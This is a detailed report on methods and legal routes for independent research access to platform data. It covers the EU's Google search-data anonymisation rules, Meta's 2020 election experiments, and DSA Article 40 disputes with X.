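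A secure research environment is the most capable of these methods for studying persuasion, because researchers can follow one person from exposure to outcome, link their survey answers to their feed if they agreed, and read conversations in order. But if the company runs the environment, it can log every command, see which hypotheses the researchers have tried, and prepare its reply before they publish. If its own staff check the outputs, they can also cite privacy to delay the release of embarrassing results.

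The European Commission had a milder version of this problem while preparing its decision on search data from Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. On 11 February 2026, the Commission's experts asked for data, which they had to analyse in Alphabet's cloud environment. In March, Alphabet told them the environment had reached its maximum number of accounts. According to PPC Land, they gained effective access on 8 April, eight weeks after asking. Alphabet replied that it had never intended the system for privacy testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. University researchers have much less leverage than the Commission, so they can expect to wait at least as long.

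A second weakness is that the data a company prepares may contain errors. In an earlier request, made in March 2025, the Commission asked for one week of Irish search data. It got access in July, found inconsistencies and received a new dataset in September. Its experts could find the errors because they could examine the records. Hosting the data at a university would make it harder for the company to watch researchers, but the company would still prepare the files, so somebody independent has to check those too.

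### Remote execution

In remote execution, the researcher never sees the records. The company publishes a description of the data, often with a fake sample that has the same columns. The researcher writes a program and tests it on the sample. The company reviews the program, runs it on the real data and returns the results, adding noise if necessary.

The non-profit OpenMined develops software for outside research on company data, and has piloted its method with LinkedIn and the French video service Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote code to study the recommendation systems, the companies ran it on their own data, and the researchers received approved results. The pilots were part of an initiative on recommendation algorithms under the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. They showed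 that the method can work inside a functioning company, but did not try to estimate whether recommendations had changed anyone's views.

Remote execution suits questions that a researcher can specify in full beforehand, such as whether a ranking system shows one party's posts more often than another's. It works poorly for exploration, because real logs contain gaps, duplicated rows and undocumented codes, and a program written for a tidy sample may handle them wrongly without warning. The inconsistencies in the Irish search data might well have gone unnoticed with this method. The company also reads the whole analysis before running it, so it learns even more about the researcher's plans than the host of a secure environment does.

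### Synthetic data

A company can also train a statistical model on its real records and use the model to generate artificial ones. Researchers receive a file that looks like the original but contains no real users' records. FPF warns that a model may memorise unusual records and reproduce them, exposing real users' data. Training the model with differential privacy limits that risk.

The protection that synthetic data gives users also removes the rare cases that many audits are looking for. Suppose a chatbot encouraged dangerous delusions in 30 of a million users. Even a perfectly faithful synthetic file of 100,000 people would contain only about three such cases, and most models would make those three look more like typical users. Differential privacy strengthens this effect because it requires that no single person noticeably affect the model that generates the data, so something that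 happened to three people can barely affect it either.

Synthetic files also contain only the relationships that the model learned. If the model missed a link between late-night use and political persuasion, the file won't show it, and the researcher can't tell whether the link really exists. Synthetic data is better for preparing to work with the real data. Google must offer a synthetic dataset as one of three test samples of its search data, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, so that buyers can judge the data's usefulness before paying for it.

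### Free text and the Google search-data decision

Counts are comparatively easy to protect because they remain useful after a little random noise is added. A view total of 51,000 is still useful when the true figure is 50,000, but changes to a sentence have no comparable margin of error. During its dispute with the Commission, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the nearest common one. In an example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". Software scored the two as 97% similar, although the second no longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

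The dispute over Google's search data is the most detailed public test of how to protect free text at scale. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open up markets that a few companies dominate, requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In March 2024, Google began offering a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed identical words in the previous 13 months. PPC Land reports that this rule, together with a second threshold on results, removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches, because popular queries recur often. One company bought a licence, and it took only a small sample.

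On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified a different method. In simplified form, Google must take five steps each day:

1. Remove account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that connect one person's queries.
2. Split each query into names, addresses, numbers and single words, and keep it only if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for every one of these parts.
3. Drop queries longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language.
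4. Replace the user's location with a large region, and check that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, language and type of device. If too few do, use the country, and if that fails, drop the query.
5. Link successive queries only where the user was refining the same search, up to a maximum of three.

Most of the difference in usefulness comes from the second step, which tests the parts of a query separately. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) gives the example "best cardiologist Amsterdam 2024". Fewer than 30 people may have typed that exact phrase, so Google's rule would drop it, but the Commission's rule keeps it because each word is common. The Commission's rule would remove a query that pairs a little-known person's name with "flu symptoms" because of the name. Testing the parts removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries. Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026)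 had estimated that under 5% needed removing, using data from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that wants Google's data.

The Commission tightened several rules after publishing a draft in April:

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Users who must share location, language and device type | 50 | 1,000 |
| Users who must have searched for each name or word | 50 | 50 |
| Location | A cell of at least 3 km² with 1,000 signed-in users | A region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people |
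| Queries linked in a row | No fixed limit | 3 |
| Computing space | General security rules | Isolated from the recipient's other data |

Most users will be in far larger groups than the minimum. The European Commission puts 95% of them in groups of at least 29,000.

The threshold for words drew the most serious criticism, but it did not change. In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon objected that the draft tested each word separately, without checking how many people had typed the whole query. For example, every word in "headteacher gambling debt help" is common, but perhaps only one person in a region typed all four, and a colleague might guess who. They wanted k-anonymity for the complete record, with Google altering rare queries where possible instead of deleting them. Wolters Kluwer confirms that unique combinations of common words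 still pass under the final decision.

Their objection is correct, but the alternative loses much of the original text. Google attempted such a solution when it proposed replacing rare queries, and the Commission calculated that over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording. People phrase things in their own way, so a rule that protects every unusual sentence will alter or delete most of what they wrote.

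The Commission accepted some risk that people could be identified from Google's shared search data, and relied on contracts to limit it. Its paid adviser on anonymisation explains why on a personal blog (Ted, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*). The data would fail the anonymisation test if an attacker could probably find a chosen person's searches, probably identify who made a randomly chosen search, or identify many people by simple methods. A few identifiable records would not make it fail. Ted writes that differential privacy, which protects against any attacker, would have made the data largely useless for improving search. The contracts forbid recipients to identify anyone or combine the data with other records, and independent auditors check the recipients before access and every year afterwards.

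Google said the data was unsafe, and Sergei Vassilvitskii, one of its senior scientists, warned that a Google team had identified users within two hours under the draft rules, according to The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*. The Commission answered that 10 to 15 engineers had worked on the tests for at least two months and had picked out the worst cases. None of the examples met the Commission's three criteria for failure. Google has an obvious interest in withholding the data, but Ted says some of its examples led the Commission to strengthen the rules.

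The Commission tested whether an attacker could work out which separate queries came from the same person. The attack did little better than guessing on unrelated queries, which would reveal the most about someone if linked. It did much better on very similar queries, but the testers reported a success rate of 20% in groups of 5,000 queries when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect its findings. Google found the error, which is a good argument for letting opponents examine privacy tests.

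The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), in *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing*, asked for continuing evaluation by independent experts, since Google gains from stricter rules and its competitors from looser ones. The European Commission plans a review every two years and can reopen the case if outside testing exposes a problem. However, Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, notes that competitors must pass external audits while Google reports its own figures on what its filters remove. If those filters deleted an unusual number of political queries, recipients of the data might never know. Google has appealed against the Commission's decision, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

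Researchers studying persuasion can't apply for this data, because recipients may use it only to improve search engines. The method also wouldn't transfer easily to research, because it relies on contract terms that the Commission can impose on Google by law. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, cautioned that the method might not achieve anonymity where legal or practical circumstances differ.

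These rules would remove far more from chats than from searches. The length limit for English is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. Even a message that is short for a chatbot can exceed it, such as "I rent my flat, so would the school levy on my ballot raise what I pay each month?", which has 82. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, will contribute only the first query of each session. The Commission left data from Gemini, Google's chatbot, for later discussion.

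The AOL case showed that linked queries can identify people, so the Commission's method removes the links between queries. But an auditor needs such links to follow persuasion that builds up over a long conversation. A chat also contains the chatbot's replies, which often repeat what the user disclosed, and it may describe relatives and colleagues who never used the service. The Commission's method anonymises only the person who typed the query; ordinary data protection law covers anyone else named in it. Outside researchers who want to study whole conversations will probably have to read them in a secure environment, with the users' consent or under strict legal conditions, or else rely on the automated summaries that some AI developers produce.

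### Matching the method to the question

| Audit question | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How many older users saw stories from a group of unreliable sites? | Differentially private counts | Single links and small groups disappear in the noise |
| Did groups with more exposure change their behaviour more? | Differentially private counts with the Evans and King correction | Needs many more groups; can't show cause alone |
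| Did the same people who saw a campaign later change their survey answers? | Secure environment | The host may watch the analysis and delay results |
| Does a ranking system favour one party's posts? | Remote execution | The company reads the code first, and data errors are hard to spot |
| Will an analysis run correctly on the real records? | Synthetic data | Can't support conclusions about rare harms |
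| Which political subjects do people in a region search for? | Filtered free text | Long queries, rare words and most sequences are missing |
| How did a chatbot change someone's mind over a long conversation? | Secure environment, with the text kept inside | Quotations are hard to release, and each case takes time to review |

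## Experiments run with a platform: the 2020 US election studies

The Facebook link data contained no randomly assigned groups. Platforms create such groups for their own experiments but seldom let academics do so. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study as the most notable exception. During the 2020 presidential election, Meta changed what tens of thousands of consenting Americans saw on its services, and academics compared them with similar users whose feeds Meta did not change.

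Researchers at Meta began the project by approaching Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led a team that included 15 other academics. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) explains that the academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds.

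### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues set out the other responsibilities in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's later papers.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions and designs | Academics, within Meta's limits |
| Recruiting users and changing their feeds | Meta |
| Surveying participants and matching them to voting records | NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago |
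| Turning raw platform records into usable data | Meta, with code that the academics reviewed |
| Analysing the prepared data | Both |
| Paying for recruitment, participants and data collection | Meta |
| Paying for the academics' assistants and teaching cover | Foundations and universities |
| Final decisions on the analysis plan and the text | Lead academic authors |

The academics never held the raw records of individual users. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that the academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but didn't have the data on their own computers. NORC used participants' names and addresses to look up whether they had voted, and passed on the answers under anonymous numbers. According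 to the supplement by Allcott and colleagues, NORC found a sufficiently certain match for only about 48% of participants, so the checks on turnout cover roughly half the sample.

Meta could not block any paper and did not pay the academics for their work on the project, but many of them had earlier ties to the company. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), nine academic authors, including Stroud and Tucker, disclosed past or present financial relationships with Meta, such as grants, fees or shares.

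The teams also preregistered their studies by filing a plan before they had the data, which made it hard to search for a convenient result afterwards. The plan for the 2024 paper fixed the sample, outcomes, subgroups, statistical model and handling of missing answers, and it included empty versions of the main tables. It also required a correction for the number of tests. The paper has eight main outcomes on each of two platforms, and 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 false findings on average by chance alone. The correction turns each p-value into a stricter q-value, and under the plan a result counted as significant only if q was below 0.05.

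### Three months with a different feed

Three of the experiments changed people's feeds from late September to late December 2020 and surveyed them before and after the election.

In the first study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first. Figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics imply that people with this feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw 15% more political content and 43% fewer uncivil posts. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed. Political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

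The second experiment removed every reshared post from participants' Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants knew less about the news as a result, because reshares had also brought them much reliable reporting. The study found no significant effect on polarisation.

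Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that Facebook traps people in echo chambers. Meta's software predicted the politics of each of 23,377 participants and of the friends, Pages and groups in their feeds. For a random half of participants, Meta ranked content from like-minded sources lower in the feed. Those sources fell from 54% to 36% of what these people saw. Sources on the opposing side gained only 7 percentage points, and most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning.

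The treatment had no detectable effect on any of the eight main attitude measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. One reason may be that so little of a feed is political. The treatment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day, from 143 to 92. If 7% of the removed posts were political, about the share for the median US user, participants lost only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Treated participants were also more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

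### Leaving the platform, and removing the advertising

Allcott and colleagues tested a larger change by paying people to deactivate their accounts. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to do this. A random 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, while the others received $25 to stay off it for one week. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. People who left Facebook also recognised fewer real news events. They may have become better at rejecting false stories, but that effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

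Leaving Facebook also appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump. The estimate implies a shift of 1.16 percentage points in the two-party vote among participants, enough to matter in a close election. Its q-value was 0.076, so it did not meet the threshold set in advance.

The advertising experiment, which Allcott and colleagues published in March 2026, is a reason to treat that estimate cautiously. For six weeks, Meta removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen groups among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing all of them had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of Trump. But removing only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own lists of voters seemed to raise Trump's vote by about as much as leaving Facebook had lowered it. The uncorrected p-value was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for the deactivation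 result. Allcott and colleagues consider the advertising result a fluke, partly because removing all political advertisements did not have the same effect, and the deactivation result could be a fluke too.

The advertising study also shows why the advertisements were unlikely to have a large persuasive effect. Campaigns mostly aimed them at their own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements the Facebook control group saw, 46% were requests for donations and 26% were attempts to persuade.

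Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, examined the concern that misinformation does most of its harm among a small group of heavy consumers. They found that exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation was highly concentrated. But reducing that exposure by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among participants who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources.

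These designs could detect small effects. An April 2025 working paper, listed in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study*, found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

### Who saw which political news

In one of the first four papers, Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and their colleagues compared the political news links that people could have seen on Facebook, the links that appeared in their feeds and the links they engaged with. The study used totals for all adult US users and involved no experiment.

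Conservatives and liberals often saw different news. Links posted by Pages and in groups had more divided audiences than links posted by individual users. Far more links had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, 97% of political links that fact-checkers had rated false reached more conservatives than liberals, although such links were a very small share of the total.

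These figures describe exposure for a whole country, which the experiments on volunteers could not do. They don't show that the links changed anyone's mind. People choose their friends and groups partly by politics, so a divided audience may reflect opinions its members already held.

### What three months without an effect can show

The experiments make it unlikely that any of these changes, made to individual feeds for a few months, would have noticeably reduced polarisation in 2020. Some readers drew much broader conclusions, including Meta's Nick Clegg, who wrote that the experiments added to the evidence against "meaningful effects on key political attitudes, beliefs or behaviors". Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* recounts that the academics disagreed with the company's interpretation.

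A null result excludes only effects above a certain size. Nyhan and colleagues had calculated that about 24,500 participants would let them detect a shift of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice, and elections can be decided by less. For the advertising study, a Cato Institute research brief puts the upper limit at 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra spending, compared with about 6 for television in earlier research. The true figure for social media may be zero, but a campaign that bought these advertisements may well have spent its money sensibly, because even a small effect may be worth paying for.

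Effects may also build up slowly. Affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook lowered it by 0.031 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062. The result isn't significant after correction, but the upper end of the interval equals about three years of the national increase. The experiment can't show what several years away from Facebook would do. Participants had also used the platforms long before the study began, so both groups would still have any lasting influence from those years.

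An experiment on individuals also cannot measure an influence that reaches everyone. For example, Facebook's ranking might reward angry posts, and candidates might respond by becoming angrier in their speeches and television interviews. Participants with a chronological feed would still hear those speeches, so they would look the same as participants with the ranked feed, even though the ranking had changed the campaign for both groups.

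The volunteers were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and the main analysis includes fewer than 0.2% of them. Researchers can weight such a sample to match the population's age or politics, but not its unmeasured susceptibility to persuasion. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it. More exposure could polarise people even if less exposure doesn't make them less polarised.

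### Wagner's verdict: independence by permission

Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read drafts and emails, and interviewed the participants. In *Science*, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that the project had "independence by permission from Meta" and should not serve as a model. Meta had credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence" in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). That is a fair description of how they interpreted and wrote up the results, but they had much less control over what they could study.

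Wagner told Hendrix that some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta did not allow this, though the researchers could remove a feature that Facebook already had.

The outside researchers also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees said Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, but either way the paper was published without the data.

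Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. There was a legitimate reason to do so, since experiments were quicker to analyse than studies that combined several kinds of records. But the first headlines were largely favourable to Facebook when 13 of the 17 planned papers had yet to be published.

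The academics protected their credibility by refusing payment, but Wagner doubts that researchers in poorer institutions or countries could afford to do the same. The project also drew on scholars already connected with Social Science One, and critics could say that Meta had vetted them in advance.

### The emergency changes to the ranking

Preregistration constrained the researchers, but Meta could still change the platform during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a letter published in *Science* in September 2024, reported that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. The chronological-feed paper had not mentioned these changes. Because the control group had the ordinary algorithmic feed, they altered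 the experiment's baseline.

Bagchi and colleagues measured the disturbance with the link data that Facebook had released through Social Science One. They counted views of news from more than a thousand outlets and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the election. The shift lasted from 3 November 2020 until early March 2021, a period that included the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that gap may have come from the emergency changes, and that readers could wrongly credit Facebook's everyday algorithm with it.

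A rough calculation suggests that the gap would shrink but not disappear. Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the algorithmic feed and about 4.4% of the chronological one. If the changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the entire experiment, that share would have been 2.6 / 0.76 = 3.4% without them. The chronological feed would then have contained about 28% more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, instead of 69% more. The right correction could be larger or smaller, because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and election rumours were rising and falling at the time.

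The findings on attitudes are harder to correct. If the emergency changes made the ordinary feed calmer, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and provides little evidence about whether the usual algorithm polarises people. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources ran during the same weeks and have the same weakness. The deactivation and advertising experiments ended around election day, so changes made after the vote can't explain their results. However, the public still doesn't know when Meta introduced most of the 63 changes.

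Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This general caution was reasonable, but it did not tell readers that the system had changed partway through the study. The editors of *Science* addressed the problem in an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). They wanted to qualify the paper's conclusions more prominently, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the project's academics, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Meta defends the project by saying that the academics worked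 independently, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because they had no control over the ranking system.

The random assignment still worked, so the two groups differed only in their feeds and the comparison is valid for Facebook as it was in autumn 2020. But readers had no description of Facebook as it was then. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could change its ranking to influence a study whenever it knows that researchers are watching, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so. A dated public record of major ranking changes would make it much easier to detect when a company does this.

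### Why the project has been hard to repeat

Of the routes described so far, only experiments run with a platform combine random assignment inside the real product with logs of what each participant saw. The logs matter as much as the randomisation because they show whether a treatment reached people. In the like-minded experiment, they revealed a technical fault that a survey would not have detected and that partly restored the old feed on 2 and 3 November. The researchers could also link each participant's exposure to their survey answers and, for about half of participants, to official voting records.

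Companies have worked with academics on other experiments, including tests of ways to reduce offensive posts on Twitter and of moderation tools on Reddit, but nothing on the scale of the election project has followed. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from Tucker's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that experiments on a platform's features generally need its cooperation, "which rarely happens". Researchers have reranked volunteers' feeds without a platform's help, but they still can't see the company's exposure logs.

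Cost is one obstacle. Payments to participants in the main deactivation analysis for staying away would have totaled about $2.1 million if everyone had complied, not counting surveys or engineering. A company that funds such a study also risks paying for evidence against itself. The academics worked unpaid for years on a project whose timing and limits Meta largely set. Publication has also been slow. By May 2025, Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* listed six journal papers. The study of untrustworthy sources appeared in July 2026, more than five and a half years after the election.

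## The European right to publicly accessible platform data

The academics in the 2020 election project could study only what Meta allowed. Since 2023, Article 40(12) of the EU's DSA has given researchers a legal right to data, but only to data that is already public on a service.

### Who owes access and who can ask for it

Only very large services must provide this access. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines as very large when at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. They include services run by Meta, Google and X, as well as TikTok, AliExpress and Booking.com, according to the law professor Steve Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. It designated ChatGPT as a search engine, although ChatGPT's conversations are mostly private. Researchers have no right to this access from smaller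 services, even if a campaign moves to one.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions for researchers. They must:

- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- request only data that the project needs, in proportion to its purpose;
- use the data solely for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

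The right explicitly extends to researchers at non-profit bodies, so they don't have to work for a university. Harm to elections and civic debate counts as a systemic risk, so most research on political persuasion qualifies easily. A study of commercial persuasion would have to show a link to another listed risk, such as harm to health or consumer protection.

These researchers don't need a regulator's approval, as they would for non-public data. The company checks whether they meet the conditions and, if they do, must give them access "without undue delay", in real time where technically possible. This should be faster than going through a regulator, but it lets the company decide who may study it.

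### Applying to a platform

Most platforms ask researchers to complete a form about their project, funding and security measures, and then to accept a contract. The best evidence on how applications are handled between these two steps concerns X, because the Commission examined the company's internal documents. Republicans on a US House committee published the resulting decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its contents.

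For the first five months after the right took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later said three employees worked on applications part-time. X sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month but gave them two weeks to answer its questions. It would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. In May 2024, the only month for which the figure appears in the published decision, X accepted 4.7% of applications.

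X also interpreted the conditions very narrowly. Marsh and Seiling describe a US researcher who wants to study influence operations against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was outside the EU, that the project concerned what people did on X rather than how X worked, and that some posts had nothing to do with Europe. The Commission rejected all three objections, so researchers can be anywhere, can study content and its use, and can collect data from other countries if it helps explain a risk in the EU.

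Rejected applicants can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission, but the Commission only looks for signs of systematic violations and does not rule on individual cases. Applicants who need a decision before an election have to go to court.

Researchers who get access must accept further restrictions. TikTok's terms require them to share publications with the company in advance, refresh their data at least every 30 days, and delete anything no longer available through its research API. Meta sends researchers lists of posts to delete and suspends those who do not comply. A researcher can therefore lose the evidence for a finding before anyone else has checked it.

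### What the research APIs leave out

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen tested how much of what users see is available to researchers. They set up two fake accounts. One browsed Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The other browsed TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, before the German federal election. An AI model picked out posts about the chosen political subject, and the accounts liked them, which influenced what the platforms recommended next. Software saved every post the feeds delivered, more than 4,000 in all.

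Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in TikTok's Research API and the Meta Content Library. TikTok lets researchers look up a video by its ordinary ID number. Meta uses different identifiers in its library, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts by account and caption and check the ambiguous ones by hand.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from the feed that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
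| Data fields available for a post, out of those sent to a browser | 32 of 186 | 100 of 236 |
| Stories and live streams | None | None |
| Delay before new material appears | Up to 48 hours | Up to 4 days for new accounts |
| Limit on requests | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a week |

The test used only one account on each platform, and the months between browsing and searching gave people time to delete posts. The Instagram figure is probably out of date. Meta's threshold was still 25,000 followers for much of the study, and 49% of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. At 100, account size alone would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts, though deleted posts would still be missing.

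Judging by their names, some of the missing data fields record whether the platform added a warning, discouraged sharing or detected AI-generated material. Without these fields, persuasion researchers who find that a false story got little attention can't tell whether users ignored it or the platform limited its reach.

Earlier tests found similar gaps. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reports that TikTok's API delivered at most 65% of 72,000 requested videos. TikTok counted deleted and private videos towards each request without returning them, which may explain much of the shortfall. But *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that found inaccurate records and videos missing from the API that were still public on TikTok. TikTok appeared to have fixed the problem in September 2024, after researchers had used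 the API to study that year's European Parliament elections. View counts may still be up to ten days behind the live figures, according to TikTok's documentation.

### How missing posts distort an estimate of reach

Bekavac and Mayer also checked how many of the TikTok posts stayed online. By 4 March 2025, a week after the account stopped browsing, 23% of all the posts and 46% of the political ones had disappeared. The instructions to the AI model that classified these posts focused on support for one party, the far-right Alternative for Germany, so the rate may differ for other political content. Between 7% and 10% of the lost posts had more than a million plays.

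Suppose a covert campaign posts 100 videos. Ninety get 10,000 views each and ten get 500,000 each, for a total of 5.9 million. By the time a researcher searches for them, 46 have disappeared, including seven of the ten popular ones, which moderators may well have noticed first. The researcher finds

51 × 10,000 + 3 × 500,000 = 2.01 million views,

or about a third of the true total.

Scaling up for the missing videos only partly corrects the estimate. If the researcher knows that 54% of the videos survived and divides by 0.54, the estimate rises to 3.7 million, which is still 37% too low. If the missing videos had been unpopular, the same correction would have made the estimate too high. The researcher also may not know how many videos are missing.

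Comparisons between campaigns can be wrong too. A campaign that breaks the platform's rules will probably lose more posts than one that follows them, so it may look smaller even if it was larger. Researchers can reduce this error by collecting posts continuously from the start, which is why delays in granting access do so much damage to election research.

### Democracy Reporting International against X

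Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies elections, has taken X to court twice over such delays. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German group that brings test cases, supported it both times.

The first case concerned the German federal election of February 2025. DRI sued on 4 February, and less than 72 hours later the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data (Euronews, 2025). X objected, and in May the court lifted the order because DRI had waited too long before suing. X did not have to hand over any data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. But the court accepted that researchers could sue X in Germany, which GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) presents as an important gain.

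DRI moved faster the second time. On 5 November 2025 it applied for data on Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election, to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference. X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the Regional Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but DRI appealed and won on 17 February 2026.

Jurisdiction was the main obstacle. Under EU rules, people usually have to sue a company where it is based, which for X means Ireland. An exception lets them bring claims over wrongful acts in the courts where the harm occurs. The Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) reasoned that refusing data prevents research that could uncover risks to society, and that this harm occurs at least partly where the research would take place. Without this exception, most researchers could not realistically enforce the right because of the cost of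 litigation in Ireland, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for DRI and GFF.

X also argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court ruled that an organisation can hold the right itself and that political aims don't disqualify it. X had to provide posts, public interactions and user information, including the names of followers, without a quota until 30 June 2026.

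The ruling is provisional, other German courts don't have to follow it, and the judge did not refer the legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court. The judge declined DRI's request to threaten X with a fine of up to €250,000, because German procedure does not provide for such a threat with this type of order. Writing in March, Alvarado Rincón and colleagues do not report whether X had handed over the data. Even if X had complied immediately, DRI would have started almost seven weeks late and missed any posts deleted in the meantime.

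### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had violated the DSA. The fine included €40 million for obstructing researchers. The rest was for X's paid blue checkmarks, which misled users about who was behind an account, and for its inadequate archive of advertisements.

The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, set quotas too low and wrongly prohibited scraping. It also decided that charging for access could unlawfully restrict research. X had been directing rejected applicants to its paid plans, and the access it gave approved researchers was equivalent to its $5,000-a-month plan. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out that offering this plan to anyone who would pay undermines X's claim that the data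 was too confidential to share.

X had to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping, followed by an independent audit. The national regulators' joint board had considered the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission responded by clarifying several requirements. X has six months to carry out the plan, until the middle of January 2027.

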